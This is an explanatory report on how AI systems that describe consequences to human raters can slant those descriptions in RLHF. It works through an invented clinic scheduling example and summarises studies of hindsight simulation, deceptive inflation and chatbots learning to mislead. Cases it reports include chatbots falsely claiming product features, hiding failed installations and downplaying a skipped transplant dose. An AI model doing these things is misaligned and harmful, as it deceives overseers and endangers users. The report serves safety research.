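# Manipulation risk when AI systems inform human judges about consequences

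## Why an AI would describe consequences to human judges

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots and software agents partly on human ratings of what the systems write or do. This works well when raters can see everything that matters, but badly when they can't see an important effect, such as what happens months later to people who followed a system's advice. Several research groups have therefore proposed giving raters a description of likely effects, usually written by an AI system. However, a system that helps describe its own conduct can win approval by making the description more appealing without improving the conduct.

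In this report, a judge is a person whose ratings feed into training. The policy is the AI system in training (in reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The verdict is the judge's rating, choice or approval. A briefing is a description of an action's likely consequences that the judge reads before giving the verdict. The briefer is whatever writes the briefing, which may be the policy, another model, a simulator or a person. Slant is a systematic tilt of the briefing towards one verdict, whether through false statements or through the choice and presentation of true ones.

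### How verdicts train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) breaks it into four steps. First, judges rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where more than one judge ranked the same output, the developers merge the rankings, for instance by majority vote. They then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly the judges would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the policy to produce outputs with higher predicted scores.

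The mathematics is short. Following the notation of Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, let *x* be a prompt, *y_w* the answer the judge chose and *y_l* the answer the judge rejected. Fitting the reward model *r* means making this quantity small, on average, over all the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability that the judge prefers the first answer. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training then pushes the policy π towards a high value of

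$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

which is the average predicted score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model the policy started as. The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, but it pursues the same objective.

Neither formula contains a term for what happens in the world. Both use only texts and verdicts, and a verdict records which answer won but not why. Training therefore also reinforces features that tend to accompany the winning answers. Hahm and colleagues built a policy whose better answers also tended to contain the word "AI". The graders (another AI model in the main experiment, with a human survey as a check) preferred those answers for their quality, but the share of answers containing the word rose from about 19% to 100%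 over training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of this stage of development, which now also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. AI models now supply many of the ratings, although companies still prize human data. But no program can check whether an action was morally acceptable, so such questions still depend on somebody's judgement.

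### What a judge cannot foresee

We will use one invented example throughout. A clinic uses an AI system to schedule appointments, and the system double-books the appointments it predicts patients will miss. For 1,000 patients a month, the average wait for an appointment falls from 20 days to 15. Fifty of the patients predicted to miss their appointments turn up and wait over two hours. Most of them are poor and don't have cars, and ten of the fifty stop coming to the clinic within a year. Judges must decide whether the system acted acceptably.

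Two well-informed judges could disagree here. One might think that cutting five days from the wait of a thousand people justifies some bad afternoons, and the other might think that a clinic should not put its delays on the patients least able to bear them. That is a real moral disagreement, and a training process can at least record it. But a judge who has seen only the booking log would see the shorter wait straight away and not the crowded waiting room, and the ten lost patients would appear a year later, if anyone looks. A judge who cares about fairness and ignores totals has the same problem, because that judge needs to know who was sitting in the waiting room.

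Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this is a general problem with ratings given in the moment, which miss harms that arrive late or build up slowly. One of their examples is a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. A satisfaction score from the first month would have captured the productivity gains but not the loss of expertise.

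Judges who lack the relevant knowledge still have to answer. According to Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, raters without expertise use fluency, confidence and length as stand-ins for quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often form an opinion on a value-laden question only when asked, using whatever considerations are in view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing RLHF data, the majority view on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that judgements of plain quality are probably steadier. If a judge forms a view on the spot, a briefing can inform that view by supplying a missing fact, but the wording of the fact will also influence it considerably.

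How much this matters depends on what the verdict is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for judges. They may stand in for the designers and try to answer as the designers would. They may supply evidence about some fact, including a moral one. Or they may hold authority, as a representative panel entitled to settle the matter. A verdict is poor evidence if the judges don't know the effects. If the judges hold authority, a slanted briefing also takes the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

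### Who writes the briefing

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge what is likely to happen. Proposals for doing this differ in form and in whether the writer of the description gains from a favourable verdict. The second difference matters more for manipulation risk.

A written forecast is the simplest form. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a language model list events that could follow from an answer. The model labels each event with a likelihood, a time frame and a severity, then identifies the groups of people affected and describes the effect on each. For the clinic, these groups would ideally include "patients without cars". The model being trained can also be the forecaster, and when one model filled both roles, its revised answers still won more comparisons than they lost on three safety benchmarks. Sun and colleagues argue that the forecaster need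 not share human values, since it only infers what comes next. That seems right for their set-up, where an AI model uses the forecasts to rewrite the answer and no human approval depends on them. The argument doesn't cover cases where the policy writes the forecast that a human judge reads, because the policy then gains from the verdict.

Another option is to show the judge an outcome as if it had already happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which a world model (a model that predicts how events unfold) writes the outcome and the judge then rates the interaction. The design keeps the simulator's account separate from what the policy told the user, so the policy is not rewarded for distorting that account.

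The judge could also question an assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, includes a case where an overseer asks an AI system to describe the main side effects of its own plan. The system may answer honestly or hide them. Here the policy itself writes the description and gains directly from it. The hope is that concealment would leave traces in the system's internal processing. By contrast, the fact-checking assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) searches the web for evidence about a sentence that a chatbot wrote, and its task is to get the label right, whatever that label is.

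Finally, a model can write a critique, which describes only flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate critiques. The models' critiques helped people find faults in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including faults that human writers had planted to mislead. Training by imitation does not reward a critic for the verdict the judge reaches, but it does not guarantee a complete critique either. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not include in their critiques. Later researchers trained critics with RLHF, which rewards a critic based on how people judge the critique rather than how they judge the action.

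*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system at the opposite extreme from a self-describing policy. Its predictor would estimate how likely a statement is, given the data, and training would never reward a prediction for its effects. The paper contrasts this with RLHF, which rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators. So far, the proposal consists of a formal argument under stated assumptions, and parts of the design are only a list of requirements.

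### Four ways a briefing can fail

A bad briefing about the clinic could come about in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest problem is honest error. Suppose the briefer has no data on how patients travel and predicts that two of the fifty will stop coming, when the true number is ten. Nobody gains from the mistake, and the next one could just as easily be an overestimate. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that honesty in their sense allows for such errors, because a predictor can report its best estimate and be wrong. Better data and a more capable model help reduce them.

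A judge overrelies on a briefing when they follow a wrong claim from an AI and would have done better alone. Jain and colleagues identified a set of cases where this could easily happen. On the 280 sentences about which their fact-checking model was least confident, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the assistant's explanations, confidence scores and labels led them to defer too much, while showing them only search results and evidence did not. In the clinic case, a judge who once worked at a reception desk may know what a missed bus does to a patient's day. That judge would be overrelying on the briefing if they let its description of the delays as minor override what they know.

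Training can also produce slant that neither the developers nor, in any useful sense, the model intended. If briefings that open with the five days saved and mention the fifty patients late or not at all tend to win approval, training makes them more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an effect of this kind in ordinary question answering. After standard RLHF, people working under time limits were more likely to approve wrong answers, although the model had not become better at the task. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes the resulting condition as indifference to truth, which differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of what is true.

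Deliberate deception requires that tracking. The policy estimates that ten patients will leave, and it omits the figure because including it would make approval less likely. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives researchers a testable way to distinguish deception from hallucination. A model deceives when it can recognise that a claim lacks support but presents it anyway, and a false claim is a hallucination if the model can't recognise this. The researchers rewarded small models for persuading an AI juror in historical criminal trials, then asked the models whether their own invented evidence was true. Versions from later in training were worse at spotting the same inventions. The same false claim can therefore change from deception to hallucination during training, and a test that asks only whether a model accepts its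 own briefing could become easier to pass as the briefings get worse.

Judges can rarely tell from a single briefing which of these has occurred. The sentence "a small number of patients experienced delays" could result from poor data, a habit that training rewarded, or concealment. A pattern may show over many briefings, because honest errors should fall roughly equally on both sides of the truth, while slanted ones tend to favour whatever wins approval. Overreliance can accompany any of the other three and makes each more harmful.

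When judges read briefings, their verdicts depend on both the action and the text that describes it. A briefing can improve the verdict or give the policy control of it, depending on what can change the text. If the text changes only when the action's effects change, the policy can raise its score only by acting differently, for example by no longer double-booking patients who depend on the bus. If the policy can change the text without changing the effects, it can get the same score, probably more easily, by removing the sentence about the fifty patients while they go on waiting. Many practical designs would fall between these two cases. For instance, a separate briefer may still have to rely on the policy's own notes about what it did.

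## Feedback on simulated outcomes and the condition it depends on

Hindsight simulation aims to give judges a briefing that the policy cannot make more favorable to itself just by choosing its words. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), and tested it mainly on a shopping chatbot.

### How the method works

In one of their scenarios, a user wants the cheapest TV with 8K resolution. The chatbot has information about the features of three TVs, and the user doesn't. Training goes as follows:

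1. The user asks which TVs have 8K resolution, and the chatbot answers.
2. The user buys one of the TVs or leaves without buying.
3. A world model describes the outcome, for instance that the new TV doesn't have 8K resolution after all.
4. The judge, who knows both the conversation and the outcome, compares this experience with one from another shop and picks the better one.
5. Developers train the chatbot on many such comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

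Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3, so the judge has to guess how the purchase will turn out. In this scenario, a chatbot trained that way told the user that the cheapest TV, at $1,010, had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's information didn't specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended a $1,438 TV that did have 8K resolution.

Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, served as the user, the judge and the world model during training, so no human gave feedback. To check that it was a reasonable substitute for people, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The model's shop preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

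### Whose beliefs the verdict relies on

The case for the method rests on two definitions. Let *s* be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including whether each TV really has 8K resolution. Let *z^H* be the user's state of mind at that point, including whatever the chatbot has led them to believe. The user then acts, and their utility is the sum of the rewards that follow:

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

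Here *k* is the moment the conversation ends, *N* is the number of later steps included, *a_t* is what the user does at step *t*, and *r* is how good the result is by the user's own preferences. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write *EU(s, z^H)* for the average utility of someone who starts in world *s* with state of mind *z^H*. The foresight value is

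$$\overrightarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H(\cdot\mid z^H)}\big[EU(s,z^H)\big]$$

and the hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\big[EU(s,z^H)\big]$$

The foresight value and the hindsight value average the same quantity over possible states of the world, but they use different probabilities for those states. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs, *b^H*, so a chatbot that falsely convinces the user that the cheap TV has 8K resolution raises this value. The hindsight value uses the world model's probabilities, *P^W*, which are based on its own information, *z^W*. The same false claim lowers this value, because it leads the user to buy a TV that the world model predicts will disappoint them.

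The user's state of mind rightly appears in both formulas, since advice is supposed to affect what people decide. RLHS is meant to stop the advice from also affecting the forecast of the decision's consequences.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the judge needs to see. Suppose the judge sees *N* steps of the outcome. Then the probability that the judge prefers one outcome to another lies within the range

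$$\sigma\!\left(\kappa\left(\Delta R\pm\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{max}-r_{min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

where Δ*R* is the true difference in total reward, κ measures how reliably the judge picks the better outcome, and *r_max* and *r_min* are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The fraction is the most that the unseen future could add to the difference. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is about 6.3 after 10 steps but only 0.09 after 50. A long enough view therefore brings the judge's choices as close as one likes to those of a judge who sees everything.

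This holds if rewards have fixed limits, if later rewards count for less, and if the judge's choices follow the logistic curve (an assumption called Boltzmann rationality). In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also assume that people can accurately assess the rewards they have already received. But the formula has no term for simulator error. Running a poor simulator for longer could make a verdict worse, since each predicted step builds on earlier mistakes.

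Discounting also matters for the clinic, as does the length of the simulation. A simulation that stops after six months may miss most of the ten patients who leave within the year. If it runs for twelve months and γ is 0.9 per month, a departure in the last month counts for 28% of what it would count for today. Some judges would reject that discount for patients losing their medical care, though it may be a sensible way to value a TV.

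### What happens without a briefing

In the shopping experiments, true utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature the user required. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid, so the best possible score is 1. Liang and colleagues put satisfaction ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 as well. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, which they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

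| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate, with no outcome shown | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Full ("oracle") hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, users were almost perfectly satisfied, but most chose a product without the feature they needed. Their average utility was −0.71, which is only possible if at least 71% of them did so. Partial hindsight, which gives the judge limited information about the outcome, lowered ratings but raised average utility above zero. The pattern was the same with direct preference optimisation, where utility was −0.51 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues also saw improvements on restaurant recommendations and course advice.

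They then tested the chatbots, which were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with direct preference optimisation, on 200 people. Each person got a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots through a menu of prepared exchanges, and decided whether to buy. Just after deciding, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, which depended on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 0.64 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

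*Machine Bullshit* reports how the chatbots trained on immediate feedback earned their ratings. Before this training, Llama-3-8B claimed that a product had the desired feature in 20.9% of cases where its information didn't specify the feature, and in 11.8% of cases where its information showed that the feature was missing. After the training, these figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. Comparisons with the model's internal probabilities suggested that the training had mainly made its claims less faithful to those probabilities, rather than making the probabilities less accurate.

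These results bear on whether to brief judges at all. Judges who see only the action, to avoid a slanted briefing, still rely on a forecast. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people who rate an unfinished course of action imagine how it will continue and rate what they imagine. In the shopping task, the chatbot supplied most of the material for that imagined future, and users who were not shown the outcome had nothing to check the chatbot's account against.

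The clinic's judges would be in a similar position if the booking log came with a note from the policy that average waits had fallen by 25%. Even without a note, the policy could influence their expectations by favouring actions whose benefits appear before their costs. An uninformed judge is therefore a poor standard of neutrality, and even a somewhat slanted briefing could be better than none.

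The experiments support this argument better than they support briefing human judges in particular. The shoppers had no other way to learn about the hidden features, which probably made them unusually easy to mislead. People took part only after the models had been trained, and what they learned about their purchases was true. Nobody tested whether human judges give better verdicts for training after reading a simulation that may be wrong.

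### When the policy can influence the simulator

Liang and colleagues accept that a world model will make mistakes. Their key premise is that these mistakes "are independent of the outputs presented to the user", so the policy has no incentive to distort them. Suppose the clinic's simulator predicts too few departures, which leads the judge to rate double-booking too highly. If that error stays the same however the policy describes its bookings, the policy can't raise the rating further by writing more flattering notes.

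This independence covers only what the policy writes. To be useful, a simulator's predictions must depend on what the policy does. For example, the world model in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which helps train an agent that plays text games, predicts what the agent will observe after a proposed action. The simulator's errors can therefore vary from one action to another. If the clinic's simulator underestimates how often patients without cars give up after a long delay, double-booking them will look better than double-booking anyone else. Training will then favour double-booking them, even if the policy writes nothing misleading.

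A chatbot's words are harder to separate from its actions, because giving advice is the action. Liang and colleagues therefore separate the model of the user from the model of the world. The user model includes the conversation, since the advice affects what the user buys. The world model needs only the purchase as input, so developers can keep the conversation out of its prompt. This works for TVs because nothing the chatbot says can change a TV's resolution. It would work less well if the clinic's system also wrote to patients about delays, since the tone of a letter might determine whether someone comes back. Leaving the letter out of the simulator's prompt would miss that effect, but including it could let reassurances in the letter skew the simulated outcome even if they had no effect on patients.

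The forecaster that Sun and colleagues use has to read the policy's output to generate the events that follow from it. Suppose the clinic's policy adds the sentence "we contacted all affected patients" to its report. A language model that reads this will probably predict fewer departures, whether or not anyone contacted the patients. The policy can then get a better forecast by adding a sentence, which the independence condition should prevent.

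A policy could still manipulate the judge even if the simulator never sees the policy's text, because the judge in RLHS considers the conversation along with the outcome. For example, the policy could tell the judge in advance that some early delays are normal, and the judge might then forgive delays that the simulator had predicted correctly.

Keeping the prompt clean also doesn't help if training changes the simulator itself. This could happen when one model both acts and predicts, as in some recent AI agents. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains a single model to minimise

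$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{WM}(\theta)$$

The first term improves the agent's choice of actions, the second improves its predictions of what it will observe after acting, and λ sets the weight on prediction. Both terms adjust the same parameters θ. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses a similar objective but concentrates the prediction term on selected observations. Both methods use prediction to make agents more capable, and neither involves briefing a human judge. But if developers took their simulated outcomes from such a model while also training it on judges' approval, every update to its answers would also change the simulator.

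The simulator wouldn't necessarily become more flattering. If developers reward only the answers, the training algorithm doesn't directly reinforce optimistic simulations. Optimism could still spread from the answers to the simulations, because training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on other tasks. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback about shopping, its accuracy at recognising invented answers to general questions fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They didn't test whether its forecasts also changed.

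The prediction term works against this, since it penalises forecasts that don't match what the agent then observes. That should help with effects that appear within a training episode. It can't correct a forecast about patients who leave a year later, because training ends before anyone observes those departures.

Independence fails most completely if developers train the simulator on approval. They might do this with good intentions, for example by asking judges which of two forecasts they found more useful. Judges can't check a forecast about next year, so they would rate it by how clear and plausible it seemed. The simulator and the policy would then both be trained to win the same people's approval. If those people preferred hearing that things had turned out well, optimistic forecasts would win approval for both the simulator and the policy's actions.

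Keeping the simulator fixed prevents this kind of drift, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulator measures the right thing. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen simulator to provide rewards before any real user sees the agent's output. This simulator predicts how users engage with recommendations, so a policy trained on its predictions would learn to hold people's attention, which may or may not be good for them.

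### Was the simulator frozen?

Liang and colleagues write that their theoretical result holds even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. To test this, they had Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. With PPO, true utility reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated them and −0.71 with immediate feedback, so the less accurate simulator kept most of the benefit.

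Liang and colleagues don't say whether they froze the simulator, but they do say that they collected the comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and then trained the chatbot against that reward model. On this description, the simulator was used only before PPO began changing the chatbot. It was almost certainly a copy of the model from before training, and so was frozen in effect. The result therefore doesn't seem to show that a policy can safely brief its own judges.

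The result therefore shows that a weak simulator can be good enough when the policy can't change it. It doesn't show what would happen if the simulator changed along with the policy. That would matter if developers collected a second batch of comparisons after training and used the updated model to simulate the outcomes. An experiment could test this by comparing simulations from the updated and original models over several rounds and checking both against the product information.

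### From product features to moral consequences

Training with partial hindsight did not rule out misleading answers, even in the shopping task. In one scenario, a user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the user that the $950 dishwasher was the only one that met the requirement, and the user bought it. An outcome report on that purchase would accurately show that the racks adjust but would omit the cheaper dishwasher. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure case and acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices, because the judge doesn't learn about all the other items.

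To spot this problem, a judge needs to know what would have happened otherwise. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes human evaluation as counterfactual because people compare what happened with what could have happened. The clinic's judges might approve of double-booking after seeing an accurate account of its effects, then change their minds on learning that reminder calls would have shortened the wait just as much. A simulator would have to describe these alternatives too. If the policy chose which alternatives to include, it could leave out the ones that made its action look bad.

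Shopping was also an easy test for the simulator. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues write that the system gave judges ground-truth information about their purchases. In the later version, they write that a world model simulated the outcome. The main results are the same in both versions. Either way, anyone could check a simulated outcome against a table of product features that contained the correct answer.

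The clinic has no such table. Its simulator would have to predict how people will behave over a year and then select what to report. It could give the average wait, the longest wait, the number of patients who left, or the wages people lost while waiting. People who agree on every prediction may still disagree about which of these belong in the briefing. The clinic's judges also have to weigh effects on other people, whereas the shoppers were judging their own purchases by their own requirements.

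A simulator could satisfy the independence condition and still consistently report averages. The policy couldn't change this with its notes, but training would favour actions that improve the average at the expense of a few people in response. Sun and colleagues come closer to this kind of problem than the shopping experiments do, because they wrote test prompts about indirect harm, meaning bad effects that aren't immediately obvious. However, a better answer on such a test doesn't establish that the events their forecaster predicted would have happened.

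Real outcomes could provide a check on the simulation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) calls for methods that follow how people's evaluations change. The clinic could survey patients after a year and compare their answers with the simulated outcomes. It would have to contact former patients too, because a waiting-room survey would miss the ten people who had stopped coming.

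## How training can reward a slanted briefing

A simulator that the policy can't influence is one extreme. At the other extreme, the policy writes the briefing itself, so the verdict rewards the description along with the action. Let *a* be the action, *b* the briefing, and *r(a, b)* the probability that a judge approves the action after reading the briefing. If training moves the policy from *a* and *b* to a new action *a′* and a new briefing *b′*, the gain in approval splits exactly into two parts:

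$$r(a',b')-r(a,b)=\underbrace{r(a',b')-r(a,b')}_{\text{acting differently}}+\underbrace{r(a,b')-r(a,b)}_{\text{describing differently}}$$

Only the first part affects the clinic's patients, but training rewards the sum of both. Some of the second part may be harmless or even useful. If a judge wrongly assumed that the clinic had sent the fifty late patients home untreated, a briefing that corrected this would raise approval and improve the verdict. But training rewards a correction and an omission equally if they raise approval by the same amount.

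### Three true briefings

Suppose the clinic's policy always double-books the same way and describes the effects in one of three ways. Every statement in the three descriptions is true. The approval rates are invented for this example.

| What the briefing includes | Approval | Use before training | Use after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average wait down from 20 days to 15; fifty patients waited over two hours, most of them poor and without cars; ten of them stopped coming within a year | 45% | 33% | 4% |
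| Average wait down from 20 days to 15; fifty patients waited over two hours | 60% | 33% | 18% |
| Average wait down from 20 days to 15; some patients had delays on the day | 75% | 33% | 79% |

The last column follows from the RLHF objective, which is average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best possible policy under this objective, that policy uses each briefing with probability

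$$\pi^*(b)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}{\sum_{b'}\pi_{ref}(b')\,e^{r(b')/\beta}}$$

where π_ref is the starting model. With β at 0.1, the three exponentials are about 90, 403 and 1,808. The starting shares are equal, so dividing each exponential by their total gives the new shares. Average approval rises from 60% to about 71%, and the patients wait exactly as long as before. If 45% is what well-informed judges think, the average verdict is now 26 points too favourable.

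Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to study why chatbots agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that for any trait *g* of the output,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

A trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exponentiated reward among the starting model's outputs. Let *g* be 1 if the briefing mentions the ten lost patients and 0 otherwise. Briefings that mention them tend to get low approval, so their share falls from 33% to 4%.

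The calculation requires only that the policy's writing varies and that judges respond to the variation. It doesn't depend on what the policy believes or wants. A model that began by mentioning the lost patients at random would develop the same slant.

The result depends heavily on the policy's starting habits, though. If the policy had begun by writing the full briefing 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it would still write the full briefing 80% of the time after the same training. But developers often train in several rounds, and a second round starting from that result would bring the full briefing down to 19%.

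The policy's starting habits also affect whether training improves the action instead of the briefing. Suppose that 1% of the time the policy spares patients without cars, reports this fully, and wins 75% approval. Double-booking with the most favourable briefing scores the same, so training multiplies the frequency of both by the same factor. The fairer schedule rises from 1% to 2.3%, while the favourable account of the old schedule rises from 33% to 77%. Even if every judge approved of the fairer schedule, it would reach only 22%. Halving β would then raise it to 81%, so stronger optimisation can favour better behaviour if judges reward it clearly enough. But a language model can probably vary its wording more easily than its plans, so favourable descriptions would start out more common than better plans.

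Standard training algorithms only approximate the formula. The reward also usually comes from a model fitted to comparisons, and that model's scores are on a different scale from approval rates. These complications change the size of the shift, and an inaccurate reward model could change its direction. But training still rewards slant if the reward model has learned judges' preference for the shorter account.

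### What a judge sees of the action

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on verdicts that judges gave after reading the model's own account of an action's consequences. The central risk is therefore an inference from related results, some of them theoretical.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with judges who see only part of what happened. It mentions the possibility of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing, but excludes this case by assuming that what the judge sees depends only on the state of the world. The policy in this analysis can therefore arrange the evidence but can't give the judge its own account of it.

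In one example, an agent installs software and the judge reads a log. The agent can use a setting that hides error messages. When the log contains nothing about a package, the judge has to guess whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install it. If the judge thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide failed installations.

To generalise this, let *G* be the true value of what happened and *G_obs* the value the judge expects from what they saw. The judge's overestimation error is max(0, *G_obs* − *G*), and the underestimation error is max(0, *G* − *G_obs*). Compared with an optimal policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases the average overestimation error and looks better to the judge. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimation error but achieves less real value. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF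 favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same state of the world always looks the same to the judge.

Making judges more suspicious does not fully solve the problem, because it can lead to overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, so a judge who distrusts silence drives the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants. A clinic system with suspicious judges might have receptionists phone hundreds of patients to collect statements that they didn't mind waiting, instead of making reminder calls.

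Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the judge knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Such a judge would take a briefing that omits departures as a sign that patients had left. They call this case unrealistic, and it is especially unrealistic during training, because the policy's behavior keeps changing.

### Arguments that win approval

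*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. In its question-answering task, which somewhat resembles a briefing, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. The reward depended on both the answer and the argument. Wen and colleagues used two versions of the reward, one learned from people's general preferences between chatbots and the other from ratings of answers with arguments. In a separate programming task, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly imitated how people checked programs.

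After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
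| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. It also picked real passages from the story that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked the quotes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness alone, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

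These figures need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the model's response. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The model in training saw only a short excerpt of the story, which in 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

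Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both sides the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and increases in reward no longer came at the expense of correctness. When they removed the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong this incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

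That criticism seems right for ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the reward model the relevant text. It is weaker for briefings about the future, because the clinic's judges can't look up next year's departures and so are much like a reward model without the story. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was a deliberate part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a model is more likely to improve its answers when the judge or reward model scoring them can check them. The corrected experiment also gave the model a realistic chance of being right. A model briefing the clinic without data on who will leave would lack that chance, and might be able to improve only by giving a more persuasive account.

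Even a full set of facts wouldn't let a judge verify a model's explanation of its own decision. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) notes that a judge or reward model reads only the generated text and so can't tell whether an explanation matches how the model reached its decision. If a briefing claims that the clinic's system double-booked certain patients "to reduce waits for everyone", a judge could check whether waits fell but not whether that was why the system double-booked them.

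### Leaving out the bad consequences

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the content of a consequence briefing. The researchers trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to do something risky, such as skipping a dose of medication after an organ transplant. The chatbot replied, the user decided, and the conversation continued. Users who took the risk had a good experience in the simulation, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

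The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, which made users much more likely to take the risk. It told the transplant patient that missing one dose probably wouldn't make much difference. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had already gone through safety training and the method relied on random variation in its answers to find higher-scoring ones. When the researchers let trained models reason in a private scratchpad, they saw some strategic manipulation, but more often they saw reasoning that rationalised whatever training had rewarded.

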